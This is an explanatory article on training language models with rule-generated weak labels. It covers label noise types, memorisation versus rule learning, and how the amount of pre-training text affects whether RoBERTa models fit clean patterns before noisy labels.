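# Why language models pre-trained on more text fit clean patterns before noisy labels when trained on weak labels

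## Weak labels, label noise and the order in which models learn

Weak supervision means training a machine-learning model on cheap, unchecked labels, most often ones that simple rules assign. Many of these labels are wrong, but for part of its training a language model can still predict the true labels better than the rules do. It then loses this advantage as it fits the errors. Whether the advantage appears at all seems to depend on how much ordinary text the model was pre-trained on.

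These language models are trained in two phases. In the first, pre-training, the model processes a large body of unlabelled text, called the pre-training corpus, with some of the words hidden or cut off. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the missing words more probable. For example, a model can better fill the gap in "the plot was so thin that I ___ before the end" if it encodes some grammar and some information about how people react to bad films. Researchers measure the corpus in words or in tokens, which are the words and word pieces that software splits text into.

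Fine-tuning then fits the model to one task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard version, in which a classifier with random starting weights is added on top of the pre-trained model and the two are trained together on labelled examples. Each step takes a small batch of examples and shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, which is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the training label. The loss is calculated from that label whether or not it is correct.

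### Labels from rules

*Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) uses the common division of weak supervision into incomplete (some examples have no label), inexact (an annotator narrows the label down to a few candidates) and inaccurate (some labels are wrong). Only inaccurate supervision matters here, so "weak label" will mean a cheap label that may be wrong, whether it comes from a rule, a knowledge base, a crowd worker or another model.

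When the source is a rule, the usual tool is the labelling function, a small program that gives a label to every text it matches and abstains on the rest. Ren, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Denoising Multi-Source Weak Supervision for Neural Text Classification*, wrote a set of them for reviews from the film website IMDb. A review that contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented" counts as positive. So does one with "well written", "absorbing" or "touching". "Boring", "dull" and "fell asleep" make it negative, and so does the phrase "than this", presumably because reviewers like to say that they have seen better films than this. (They also say that they have seen nothing funnier than this, and the rule marks that as negative too.)

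Several labeling functions may match the same text and disagree. The simplest way to combine their votes is to take the majority, ignoring abstentions. Ren and colleagues give an example from a real restaurant review. The reviewer's husband had been "pleased" with an earlier visit, the staff were "friendly", and the dinner was "awful". Two keyword rules vote positive and one votes negative, so the majority label is positive even though the review is clearly a complaint.

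*WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that much later work uses, collects 22 datasets with their labelling functions. Its IMDb set has 20,000 training reviews and five functions. At least one function matches 87.58% of the reviews, but a single function matches only 23.60% on average and is right on 69.88% of those. The five functions together cast about 1.2 votes per review, so very often only one function votes and voting can correct few errors. Zhu, Shen and colleagues report that the merged label is right for 73.86% of the test reviews. Roughly one label in four is therefore wrong, and a model trained on these labels is useful only if it makes fewer errors than they contain.

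### Random and patterned label noise

The same share of wrong labels can come about in a quite different way. Researchers who want to control the amount of error often start from clean labels, meaning labels taken as true, usually from careful human annotators, and flip some of them by chance. The standard recipe is uniform-flip noise, which Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) set out in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, a study of a widely used pre-trained language model. Take k classes and a noise level ε. For a text whose clean label is i, the training label is

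- i, with probability 1 − ε;
- any particular other class j, with probability ε/(k − 1).

With four news topics and ε = 0.4, a sports story keeps its label with probability 0.6 and gets each of the other three labels with probability 0.133. Within a topic, a story's wording doesn't affect these probabilities. This is called random label noise because the wrong labels are assigned by chance.

(Noise levels from different papers do not always compare. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, list a common variant that draws the new label from all the classes, the true one included. Some "corrupted" labels then stay correct, and with two classes a nominal 40% of noise means 20% of wrong labels.)

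In patterned label noise, the wrong label depends on features of the text. Researchers call it feature-dependent or instance-dependent noise, and labelling functions routinely produce it. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues use news in Hausa and Yorùbá, where one rule assigns the topic "Africa" from a list of African countries and their capitals. This rule probably mislabels stories that mention Nairobi or Ghana but are about something else.

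The table compares the two kinds of noisy labels on six invented reviews. The third column gives the labels from the IMDb keyword rules above, and the fourth gives the clean labels with two of the six flipped at random.

| Review | Clean label | Label from keyword rules | Label after random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful from the first scene to the last. | positive | positive | negative (wrong) |
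| Beautiful pictures, no story. | negative | positive (wrong) | negative |
| A talented cast, thrown away. | negative | positive (wrong) | negative |
| Dull, and an hour too long. | negative | negative | positive (wrong) |
| Absorbing and well written. | positive | positive | positive |
| I fell asleep twice. | negative | negative | negative |

Both sets of labels are correct for four of the six reviews. A short rule can reproduce the whole keyword column, including its errors, and can also label new reviews. Reproducing the random column requires a list of the reviews with their labels.

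The type of noise determines whether a model can become more accurate than its training labels by learning their statistics perfectly. Suppose a model does this and gives each new text the label that such a text would most probably have in the training data. Under uniform-flip noise, that label is the clean one as long as 1 − ε > ε/(k − 1), or equivalently ε < (k − 1)/k. The model can therefore beat its labels if fewer than half of them are wrong with two classes, or fewer than three quarters with four. Under keyword noise, the most probable label for a text whose only keyword is "beautiful" is "positive", whatever else the text says. A model that learns these labels perfectly is therefore exactly as accurate as the keyword rules, and it can only do better by failing to learn some of the patterns in the labels.

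Statistical theory often excludes this case by assumption. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, a 2026 paper that covers both class-dependent and instance-dependent noise, requires that for every text, the chance of a positive label flipping to negative and the chance of a negative label flipping to positive add up to less than one. For a text that only the "beautiful" rule matches, the first chance is zero and the second is one, so they add up to one and the condition fails.

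### Memorising a label and learning a rule

A model that reproduces a wrong training label may have learned a rule that produces the error, or it may have memorised the label, meaning that it fit that particular example's label without a pattern that would predict it. Testing the model on new text can distinguish the two. A model that has learned the keyword rule will wrongly label the new review "Beautiful, and I wanted my money back" as positive. A model that has only memorised "positive" for the training review "Dull, and an hour too long" would not be expected to mislabel a new complaint about length.

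Baygorrea and Gomes measured the difference for random noise. They trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after replacing a share of the labels with wrong digits drawn at random. They then computed how much information a network's predictions contained about the wrong label beyond what the true digit provided. On the training images, this quantity rose as the networks fitted more of the wrong labels. On test images, with wrong labels freshly drawn by the same procedure, it stayed near zero, as expected, because the noise had no pattern that the networks could apply to new images. With keyword errors, the test value would not be zero. The researchers note that the training-set measure alone cannot be used to distinguish memorised labels from learned structure in the noise, and that it works as a measure of memorisation here because random noise has no structure.

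The border is less sharp in practice than in the definitions. If a rule mislabels three reviews out of 20,000, the errors form very little pattern, and a model that fits those three labels may well be memorising them one at a time.

### Simple patterns before random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that networks can memorise on a large scale. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, and trained ordinary image networks on the result without changing any settings. One network, which reached about 86% test accuracy when trained on the true labels, fitted 100% of the random labels and scored 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20%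 of the random labels. When they randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted the whole training set, and the final test error grew steadily with the share of corrupted labels.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tracked accuracy during training on both the training data and validation data with clean labels. Validation accuracy peaked while training accuracy was still low, then fell as the networks fit the remaining training labels. The networks had first learned patterns shared by many images and only later the individual wrong labels. Over the same period, the boundaries between predicted classes became more complex, so that an imperceptible change to the image could change the prediction for a much larger share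 of validation images.

In a second test in the same paper, Arpit and colleagues examined whether some examples are easier to learn than others. They trained a network for one pass through the data and repeated this 100 times from different random starts. With real data, the network got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run, as one would expect if a few simple patterns explain the easy ones. With random labels, the examples differed much less, but still by more than chance, which the researchers took as a sign that the networks used some shared patterns even on random labels.

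Practitioners can use the peak for early stopping, which means ending training before the model has fitted all the labels, usually when accuracy on held-out data is highest. Fine-tuned language models also have such a peak, at least under random noise. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues show it for BERT on news topics with 40% uniform noise.

A language model can learn clean patterns before noisy labels even without pre-training. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small language model from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of them with a wrong answer. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all of the mislabelled additions, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000, it began to switch to the wrong answers in its training data.

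Networks do not always learn clean labels before wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that, in other arithmetic tasks, networks memorised the wrong labels faster than the clean ones, and the difference was larger when wrong labels were few. These networks fitted the whole training set quickly but improved on new problems only much later, a delay known as grokking. Du and colleagues mention grokking as the known exception to their result. Whether a network learns the general pattern first apparently depends on how easily it can find that pattern.

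In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) trained two copies of an image network, one on clean labels (95.36% test accuracy) and one on labels with 50% noise (58.35%). They then trained each copy on a single photograph of a deer labelled "cat". The less accurate network fit the wrong label after 2 steps, and the more accurate one after 99. Accurate networks also tended to fit a new, correctly labelled image faster. If pre-training on more text affects a language model as clean labels affected the image network, the model should learn the true pattern sooner and take longer to fit each wrong label.

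But this argument is about random errors. A keyword rule is itself a pattern, and more pre-training might make it easier to learn too. Zhu, Shen and colleagues used labels from rules in their 2023 experiment, where they saw an early lead after pre-training on billions of words but none after one or ten million. Most of the evidence on memorisation, however, comes from randomly flipped labels. It is therefore still unclear whether more pre-training text widens the gap between when a model fits the true pattern and when it fits the errors, and for which kind of error.

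## Training on weak labels after pre-training on one million, ten million and billions of words

Zhu, Shen and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning on weak labels performed about as well as methods designed to resist label errors, once each model had also trained on a few clean labels. Plain fine-tuning includes no such protection, so they suspected that the resistance came from pre-training. To test this, they swapped in models pre-trained on much less text and recorded which labels each model fitted.

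### Three models and eight datasets

All three models are versions of RoBERTa, which the paper *RoBERTa* (2019) introduced as BERT retrained on more text with larger batches. One is the published RoBERTa-base. The other two come from *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), in which Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues pre-trained RoBERTa models from scratch on one million, ten million, 100 million and one billion words, and kept the three at each size that best predicted held-out text. Zhu and colleagues show results for one model pre-trained on one million words and one pre-trained on ten million.

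| Model | Pre-training corpus | Parameters | Kinds of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-small-1M | 1 million words | 45 million | Wikipedia, self-published e-books |
| RoBERTa-base-10M | 10 million words | 125 million | Wikipedia, self-published e-books |
| RoBERTa-base | about 30 billion words | 125 million | Wikipedia, books, news, web pages, stories |

The researchers fine-tuned each model only on weak labels, for eight datasets from the WRENCH benchmark. The main text of their paper has the curves for AGNews and OntoNotes 5.0, and an appendix has the curves for the other six.

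| Dataset | Task | Score of the merged weak labels (%) | Training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | topic of a news story | 81.23 | 96,000 |
| IMDb | sentiment of a film review | 73.86 | 20,000 |
| Yelp | sentiment of a business review | 73.31 | 30,400 |
| TREC | type of answer a question needs | 62.58 | 4,965 |
| SemEval | relation between two things in a sentence | 77.33 | 1,749 |
| ChemProt | relation between chemicals and proteins | 55.12 | 12,861 |
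| CoNLL-03 | names in news text | 60.38 (F1) | 14,041 |
| OntoNotes 5.0 | names in mixed text | 58.92 (F1) | 115,812 |

(F1 combines the share of names that a model finds with the share of its marked names that are right. The other scores are plain accuracy.)

During training, they scored every model on the test set against the clean labels and against the weak labels that the labelling functions give the same texts. A third line in each plot shows how well the weak labels match the clean ones.

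### Reading the two scores

IMDb is a convenient example because it has only two classes. About 74% of its test reviews have a correct weak label. A perfect classifier would score 100% against the clean labels but about 74% against the weak ones, because it disagrees with every wrong weak label. A model that perfectly copied the rules behind the weak labels would score about 74% against the clean labels and 100% against the weak ones.

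Real models fall somewhere in between. With two classes, a model's answer on a mislabelled review must match either the clean label or the weak one, so each such review counts toward exactly one of the scores. The last three rows in this table are invented.

| Model | Correct on the 74 | Correct on the 26 | Clean score | Weak score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 74 | 26 | 100 | 74 |
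| Perfect copier of the rules | 74 | 0 | 74 | 100 |
| Coin flips | 37 | 13 | 50 | 50 |
| Good model, early in training | 70 | 16 | 86 | 80 |
| Same model, later | 72 | 5 | 77 | 93 |
| Mediocre model | 55 | 16 | 71 | 65 |

In general, let p be the share of test reviews with a correct weak label. Let a be the model's accuracy on those reviews and b its accuracy on the mislabelled ones, both judged by the clean labels. Then

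- clean score = p·a + (1 − p)·b
- weak score = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

and the clean score minus the weak score is (1 − p)(2b − 1). The term with a cancels. So the gap between the two curves depends only on how the model treats the mislabelled reviews, and the clean curve is on top exactly when the model gets more than half of them right.

The mediocre model in the table has a higher clean score than weak score, but it is still worse than the keyword rules (71 against 74). To beat the rules, a model needs a clean score above p, which means it must correct more of their errors than it adds of its own. For anyone who wants to use the model, the comparison with the third line in the plots matters more than the order of the two curves.

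With more than two classes, a model can also match neither the true label nor the rule's label, for example by filing a sports story under business when the rule said "world". The gap is then (1 − p)(b − c), where c is the share of mislabelled texts on which the model repeats the rule's error, and its interpretation is much the same. F1 scores can't be broken down this way, so the curves for CoNLL-03 and OntoNotes support only a rough version of that interpretation.

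### The curves

Zhu and colleagues report that the two models with small pre-training corpora tend to fit the weak labels faster than the clean ones, and have difficulty doing better than the weak labels throughout training. RoBERTa-base, by contrast, makes predictions early in training that are more accurate than the weak labels, although those are the only labels it trains on. Later, its predictions move closer to the weak labels and it loses this advantage. The researchers say that stopping training in time produces a model significantly better than its labels.

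This summarizes their results across all the datasets, and they give no figures for the size of the lead or the step at which it ends. Their caption for the six appendix datasets claims only that larger pre-training corpora improve performance on clean labels. That could be true even if a model never became more accurate than the weak labels it was trained on.

The small models' curves do, however, rule out uniform random flips as the source of the wrong labels. If labels had been flipped at random in both the training and test sets, no model could tell from the text which test reviews were mislabelled, so on average it would be as accurate on those reviews as on the others. With b equal to the clean score, the gap becomes (1 − p)(2 × clean score − 1), which is positive for any model that does better than guessing, so the clean curve should be on top. The small models' weak curves are on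 top instead, which means that the errors have a pattern and that the models have learned it well enough to repeat it on new text.

### What else differs between the models

The one-million-word model is smaller than RoBERTa-base, with 45 million parameters against 125 million and half as many layers, so its curve cannot be attributed to the corpus alone. Warstadt and colleagues tried smaller networks on the small corpora to prevent overfitting. The one-million-word model is also a very poor language model, as measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty about a hidden word. Its three versions have perplexities between 134 and 153 on held-out text, while the ten-million-word models get about 11.

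The ten-million-word model also lacks the early lead, but it has the same architecture as RoBERTa-base, so model size can't explain the whole result. Most of the evidence that the amount of pre-training text matters has to come from comparing these two models.

Zhu and colleagues tested no model pre-trained on an amount of text between ten million words and the billions used for RoBERTa-base. They give two figures for RoBERTa-base: 100 billion words in a footnote and about 30 billion in the headings of their plots. Warstadt and colleagues estimate 30 billion from the 160 gigabytes of training text, and *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020), which tests the same small models, also uses about 30 billion. The increase from ten million words is 3,000-fold on the lower figure and 10,000-fold on the higher one. With either figure, the lead could appear at 50 million words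 or at five billion, gradually or all at once.

Warstadt and colleagues had already released models that could fill this gap, pre-trained on 100 million and one billion words. All had 125 million parameters and were trained on the same mixture of Wikipedia and e-books. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* tested the full set and added three RoBERTa-base models with random parameters to show what the architecture does without pre-training. Fine-tuning those models on the WRENCH labels would have taken fairly little extra work. If the one-billion-word model had fit clean patterns before noisy labels, the kinds of text could not have been the reason.

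The differences between these models could be due to the kind of text in their pre-training corpora, not only the amount. RoBERTa-base's corpus includes a large collection of news, and two of the eight tasks, AGNews and CoNLL-03, consist of news text. The small corpora have no news collection. A model that already encodes how sports reports differ from business reports may learn the true topics sooner, regardless of how many words it was pre-trained on.

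Some evidence suggests that the variety of pre-training text matters separately from its amount. *Probing Across Time* (2021) tracked what RoBERTa models learn during pre-training. The largest corpus, which also covered more domains, generally led to faster learning and better final results on all the kinds of knowledge the paper tested. Going from four to twelve gigabytes of Wikipedia brought no such benefit. At Warstadt and colleagues' ratio of words to gigabytes, four gigabytes is about 750 million words, so the comparison suggests that more of the same text adds little above that level. It doesn't cover the range between ten million and several hundred million words, where amount alone may well matter a lot.

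Training compute also rises with corpus size. The three ten-million-word models were trained for 10,000 to 31,000 parameter updates, with 512 or 1,024 sequences per update. *RoBERTa* reports 100,000 updates for its first, controlled runs with the larger version of the model, one of which took about a day on 1,024 graphics processors, and 500,000 for its longest run. The small models also went over their text many times. Even the shortest ten-million-word run processed 5.1 million sequences, or one for every two words in the corpus. A model trained on ten million words for as long as RoBERTa-base would probably overfit, so it is hard to see how to separate compute from corpus size completely when the corpus is this small. It would be easier with a large corpus, by stopping the run early.

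### Preference or ability

Zhu and colleagues conclude that pre-training on more text gives a model an inductive bias, a preference among the patterns that fit its training data. They say this bias favours general linguistic patterns over the superficial ones in weak labels, which is consistent with Warstadt and colleagues' tests of feature preference on the same small models.

The curves fit this account, but they would look much the same if the small models could learn only the keyword rule. To label the review "Beautiful pictures, no story" as negative, a model has to represent that the second half outweighs the first. If pre-training on ten million words leaves that information out, or leaves it in a form that a few hundred updates cannot make usable, then the word "beautiful" is the best evidence available, and the model will follow the keyword rule without any preference for it.

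The plots show that, given the same weak labels, the models with less pre-training reproduce the rules' errors on new text, while RoBERTa-base avoids many of them for a while. They don't show whether the smaller models favour the wrong pattern or simply can't do the task well enough to beat the rules. Fine-tuning those models on clean labels would help separate the two explanations, but the plots include no such curve for any model. If the ten-million-word model reached 90% on IMDb with clean labels, it would be able to do the task, and its failure to beat 74% with weak labels would show that it favours the wrong pattern. If it reached only 72% with clean labels, it could not have beaten the rules even by resisting the errors in the weak labels.

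### Learned rules and memorised errors

Both scores are measured on texts that the models did not train on, so they show whether a model has learned the rules behind the errors but not whether it has memorised individual wrong labels. A model that had memorised every wrong label in the IMDb training set but classified all other reviews correctly would score 100% against the clean test labels and 74% against the weak ones, the same as a model that had memorised nothing and classified every review correctly.

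By the end of training, Du and colleagues' arithmetic models scored almost perfectly both on new additions and on reproducing the wrong answers in their training data. Du and colleagues found this by scoring the mislabelled training items twice, once against the wrong answer in the data and once against the correct one. The same measurement is possible with weak labels if clean labels are available for some of the training texts. Without this measurement, Zhu and colleagues' experiment cannot support the idea that models with more pre-training memorise individual errors more slowly.

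The small number of training steps also makes memorisation an unlikely cause of what the plots show. Nearly all the plots cover 100 steps (the smallest model gets 200 on OntoNotes), with batches of 32 throughout. In 100 steps a model processes 3,200 texts, which is 16% of the IMDb training set and about 3% of AGNews. Only SemEval, with 1,749 training sentences, is small enough for a model to go through it more than once. So if the drift towards the weak labels falls within the plotted steps, it begins on most datasets before the model has processed any text twice. Arpit and colleagues' image networks, by contrast, lost accuracy as they fitted the remaining wrong labels one by one. Clean accuracy falls late in training in both cases, so the graphs look similar, but a few thousand examples are enough for a model to learn a keyword rule.

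### Later tests on open checkpoints

The natural way to repeat the experiment would be with models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers publish checkpoints, the saved states of a model at many points in pre-training. Comparing a model's checkpoints varies the amount of text while keeping the architecture and the mixture of text fixed. Nobody seems to have fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on labels from rules and followed both scores, even in 2025 or 2026, so the 2023 result appears to have no direct replication.

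*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this comparison. It tested for weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model. The stronger models were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pre-training, and the labels came from models of about one billion parameters. The models judged which of two chatbot replies people would find more helpful, or which was less harmful. At the early checkpoints (about the first 15 for Pythia), the larger model failed to beat the weaker one. With further pre-training it overtook the weaker model, after which its accuracy levelled off and fluctuated. The pattern was similar for both model families and both tasks.

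Comparing checkpoints from a single run covers the amounts of text that Zhu and colleagues skipped and rules out model size and kinds of text as explanations, although compute still grows with the text. The experiment only partly matches theirs, because the weak labels came from a weaker model. Its errors probably follow patterns too, but less crude ones than a list of keywords. Yao and colleagues also froze the pre-trained network and trained only a linear classifier on its output, for a single pass through the data, to limit overfitting. This leaves little room for the late drift towards the weak labels. They plot accuracy only on clean labels, so we can't tell whether the early checkpoints reproduced the teacher's errors or were simply bad at the task.

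Their further analysis suggests that ability is the more likely explanation. A checkpoint's success with weak labels closely tracked how well a linear classifier could detect the relevant concept from the checkpoint's internal activity. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, this accounted for about 90% of the variation between checkpoints (R² ≈ 0.90), and across their tests it was a better predictor than pre-training loss. The relation is not very surprising, since both measurements come from linear classifiers fitted to the features of the same frozen network. Still, the presence of the concept in those features can explain most of the effect of pre-training in this setting.

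They also ran a small simulation that reproduces the shape of the RoBERTa-base curve. It represents the true concept as a direction in a high-dimensional space, the teacher's concept as a somewhat different direction, and the quality of pre-training as the alignment between the student's starting direction and the true one. With an alignment of 0.1, the student never beat the teacher in 2,000 steps. With an alignment of 0.7 or more, it quickly passed the teacher, levelled off, and then slowly got worse, moving back towards the teacher's error. The researchers set the alignment by hand, so the simulation shows how a better starting direction affects the student, but not how much pre-training text is needed to reach one.

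Comparisons between finished models are less useful. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained three language models on Yelp reviews with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Accuracy fell from 91% to 76% for GPT-2, from 94% to 58% for Qwen2 and from 94% to 85% for Llama-2. Qwen2 had far more pre-training text than GPT-2 but lost more than twice as much accuracy. However, the models also differ in size, architecture and kinds of text, and fine-tuning updated all of GPT-2's parameters but only small add-on modules in the others. The label errors were also random, unlike those made by keyword rules, so the results give almost no evidence about how corpus size affects training on keyword-rule labels.

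An experiment with a single model per corpus size can also mislead because a model's behaviour may change sharply between nearby checkpoints. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo3 and Apertus on problems where a shallow pattern competes with the right answer. In one test, the model reads worked sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer is not 4. OLMo3-32B got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pre-training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion, while its results on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Some effects of fine-tuning also swung from checkpoint to checkpoint. Wen and colleagues did not test weak labels, but if resistance to keyword rules is similarly unstable, two models could differ considerably for reasons unrelated to how much text they were trained on.

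This kind of luck probably doesn't explain the 2023 result. In the same study, a checkpoint that relied on the shallow pattern on one dataset often did not rely on it on another, and the correlation between datasets was usually low. If bad luck were the cause, the ten-million-word model should have failed on some of the eight WRENCH tasks and done well on others, but Zhu and colleagues describe the same tendency on all eight. This would be easy to check for the smaller corpora, where Warstadt and colleagues' three models per corpus size differ only in their pre-training runs.

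## How more pre-training text changes which features a model prefers

Zhu, Shen and colleagues explain why only RoBERTa-base had an early lead on weak labels by citing the study for which Warstadt and colleagues built their small RoBERTa models. That study tested which of two features a model relies on when its training labels fit both equally well. The models' preferences changed with the amount of pre-training text, even for features that the small models could recognise. This finding is relevant because the weak-label curves don't show whether the small models favour the keyword rule or simply can't do better.

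### Training labels that fit two features

The test set, MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set), pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features, giving 20 tasks.

| Kind | Feature | Question about the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Morphology | Is there an irregular past-tense verb, such as "slept"? |
| Linguistic | Syntactic category | Is there an adjective? |
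| Linguistic | Syntactic construction | Is it built like "Sue is eager to sleep" and not like "Sue is likely to sleep"? |
| Linguistic | Syntactic position | Is the main verb in the "ing" form? |
| Surface | Absolute position | Is "the" the first word? |
| Surface | Length | Is it longer than a set number of words? |
| Surface | Lexical content | Is the word "the" in it? |
| Surface | Relative position | Does "the" come before "a"? |
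| Surface | Orthography | Is it in title case, Like This? |

(Sue is the one who is eager, but nobody would say that Sue has the property of being likely. The two sentences look the same on the surface and differ in structure.)

In each task, the model learns to sort sentences into two classes, labelled 1 and 0. Every training sentence in class 1 has both features and every one in class 0 has neither, so each feature alone predicts all the labels. Every test sentence has exactly one of the two. These are examples from the task that sets the form of the main verb against the word "the":

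| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "ing" form | Contains "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes | 1 |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no | 1 |
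| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes | 0 |

The sentences are odd because a program generated them from templates. All four contain a verb ending in "ing", so a model has to find the main verb rather than just spot the ending. On the test pair, a model that relies on the main verb answers 1 and then 0, while one that relies on "the" answers 0 and then 1.

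Warstadt and colleagues built the test sentences from different templates than the training sentences. For features that depend on vocabulary, such as irregular verbs, they also used different words in the two sets. Otherwise, a model could do well by memorizing a template or a list of verbs, and its score would not measure its knowledge of grammar.

### The linguistic bias score and inoculation

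The linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between a model's answers on the test sentences and the labels that the linguistic feature gives them. Let n₁₁ be the number of sentences labelled 1 that the model also puts in class 1, n₁₀ the number labelled 1 that it puts in class 0, and so on. Then

score = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √[(n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀)]

A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic feature, and −1 means it always follows the surface feature. If the two labels are equally common and the model makes errors equally often on both, the formula reduces to 2b − 1, where b is the share of test sentences on which the model follows the linguistic feature. A model that follows it on three out of four sentences scores 0.5. In the weak-label experiment, b was the accuracy on texts where the two patterns disagree, so 2b − 1 also determined the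 gap between the clean and weak curves.

A score of 0 is harder to interpret because a model that guesses also scores 0. So the researchers added nine control tasks, one for each feature, with training labels that depend only on that feature. They discarded a model's results for a feature if the same model, fine-tuned with the same learning rate, scored below 0.7 on that feature's control task.

Inoculation measures how strong a model's preference is. Two models may both score −1 even though a few counterexamples would change the behaviour of only one. The method replaces 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with sentences that have only one of the two features, labelled according to the linguistic one. In a training set of 10,000 sentences, that means 10, 30 or 100 counterexamples to the surface feature.

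The experiment used 13 models, RoBERTa-base and the 12 small RoBERTa models (three for each corpus size). It ran each model on the 20 tasks at four levels of inoculation (including none) and on the nine controls. It used three learning rates for each of these, which made 267 runs per model and 3,471 in total.

### Recognising a feature and preferring it

Most models scored near the maximum on most of the control tasks, but those pre-trained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and on the "eager" construction. They could still learn to classify new sentences by the form of the main verb when nothing else in the training data predicted the label.

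When a surface feature predicted the label too, the results depended much more on the corpus:

| Pre-training corpus | Preference without inoculation | Inoculation at which the linguistic feature takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | surface | above 1%, if at all |
| 10 million words | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | surface | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
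| about 30 billion words (RoBERTa-base) | mixed, leaning linguistic | already under way at 0% |

Only RoBERTa-base leaned towards the linguistic features when the training data contained no counterexamples, and it still followed the surface feature in many runs. Its results on the tasks with the word "the" impressed the researchers most. In the training data for these tasks, "the" appears in every sentence of one class and in none of the other, but only RoBERTa-base usually classified by the linguistic feature instead.

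Most models ignored sentence length even without inoculation. Title case was the hardest surface feature to overcome, followed by the presence and position of "the". When the choice was between irregular verbs and title case, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples in 10,000 sentences to consistently use the verbs. The models pre-trained on 100 million and one billion words did so reliably only with 100 counterexamples. The models pre-trained on one million words eventually stopped using title case but never learned to use the verbs.

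So the models could recognise many of these features after relatively little pre-training, but they needed far more before they used them by default. This partly answers the question about the weak-label curves. In the main-verb tasks, the ten-million-word models could recognise the main-verb feature but still preferred the surface feature.

I would be wrong, though, to carry this over to film reviews without checking which features the study included.

 

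The researchers first tried a larger set of linguistic features and dropped several that their models could not recognise. One was whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, such as "little" and "big", which only RoBERTa-base could learn even in a control task. MSGS therefore shows that models can recognise a feature without preferring it, but only for features that small models learn easily. Whether a review is a complaint may be harder to recognise, as antonyms are, so the ten-million-word model could still be struggling with IMDb because it lacks the ability to recognise complaints.

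Increasing the corpus from ten million to one billion words clearly reduced the number of counterexamples the models needed to switch to a linguistic feature. These models share the same architecture and the same mixture of Wikipedia and e-books. But the change is modest, and the models trained on ten million and 100 million words switched within the same range. The evidence is weaker for a linguistic preference without any counterexamples, which appears only in RoBERTa-base, a model that also differs in its kinds of text and its length of training. Warstadt and colleagues place the threshold for this preference between one and 30 billion words, but the upper end of that range comes from a single model.

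### How easily a model can extract a feature

Two features can both pass a control task yet differ greatly in how easily a model finds them. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this difference predicts which feature a model will use.

They measured ease of extraction by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the sentences. A classifier trains on a first block of labelled sentences and then predicts the labels of the next block. The number of bits for each label is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave it. The classifier then trains on both blocks, predicts a third, and so on, and the bits for all the labels are added together. If a feature is easy to extract, the classifier soon gives the correct labels high probabilities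 and the total stays low. Dividing the total for the misleading feature by the total for the true one gives a ratio that is above 1 when the true feature is easier to extract.

The first test used a small network without pre-training and sequences of ten numbers. The misleading feature was always the presence of the number 2, which had a description length of about 0.4 kilobits. When the true feature was the presence of the number 1 (0.29 kilobits), the network stopped making errors once 0.1% of the training sequences were counterexamples. When the true feature was that the first number equals the last (398 kilobits), the network kept relying on the number 2 even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

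The researchers then fine-tuned pre-trained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of true and misleading features. For example, "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is grammatical because the verb agrees with "teachers". In one training set, the grammatical sentences also had a singular noun right before the verb, here "lawyer", so a model could rely on that noun instead. For each pair, the researchers found the smallest share of counterexamples the model needed to become almost perfect. The easier the true feature was to extract relative to the misleading one, the smaller this share was. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the true feature was easier to extract, models could use it without seeing any counterexamples.

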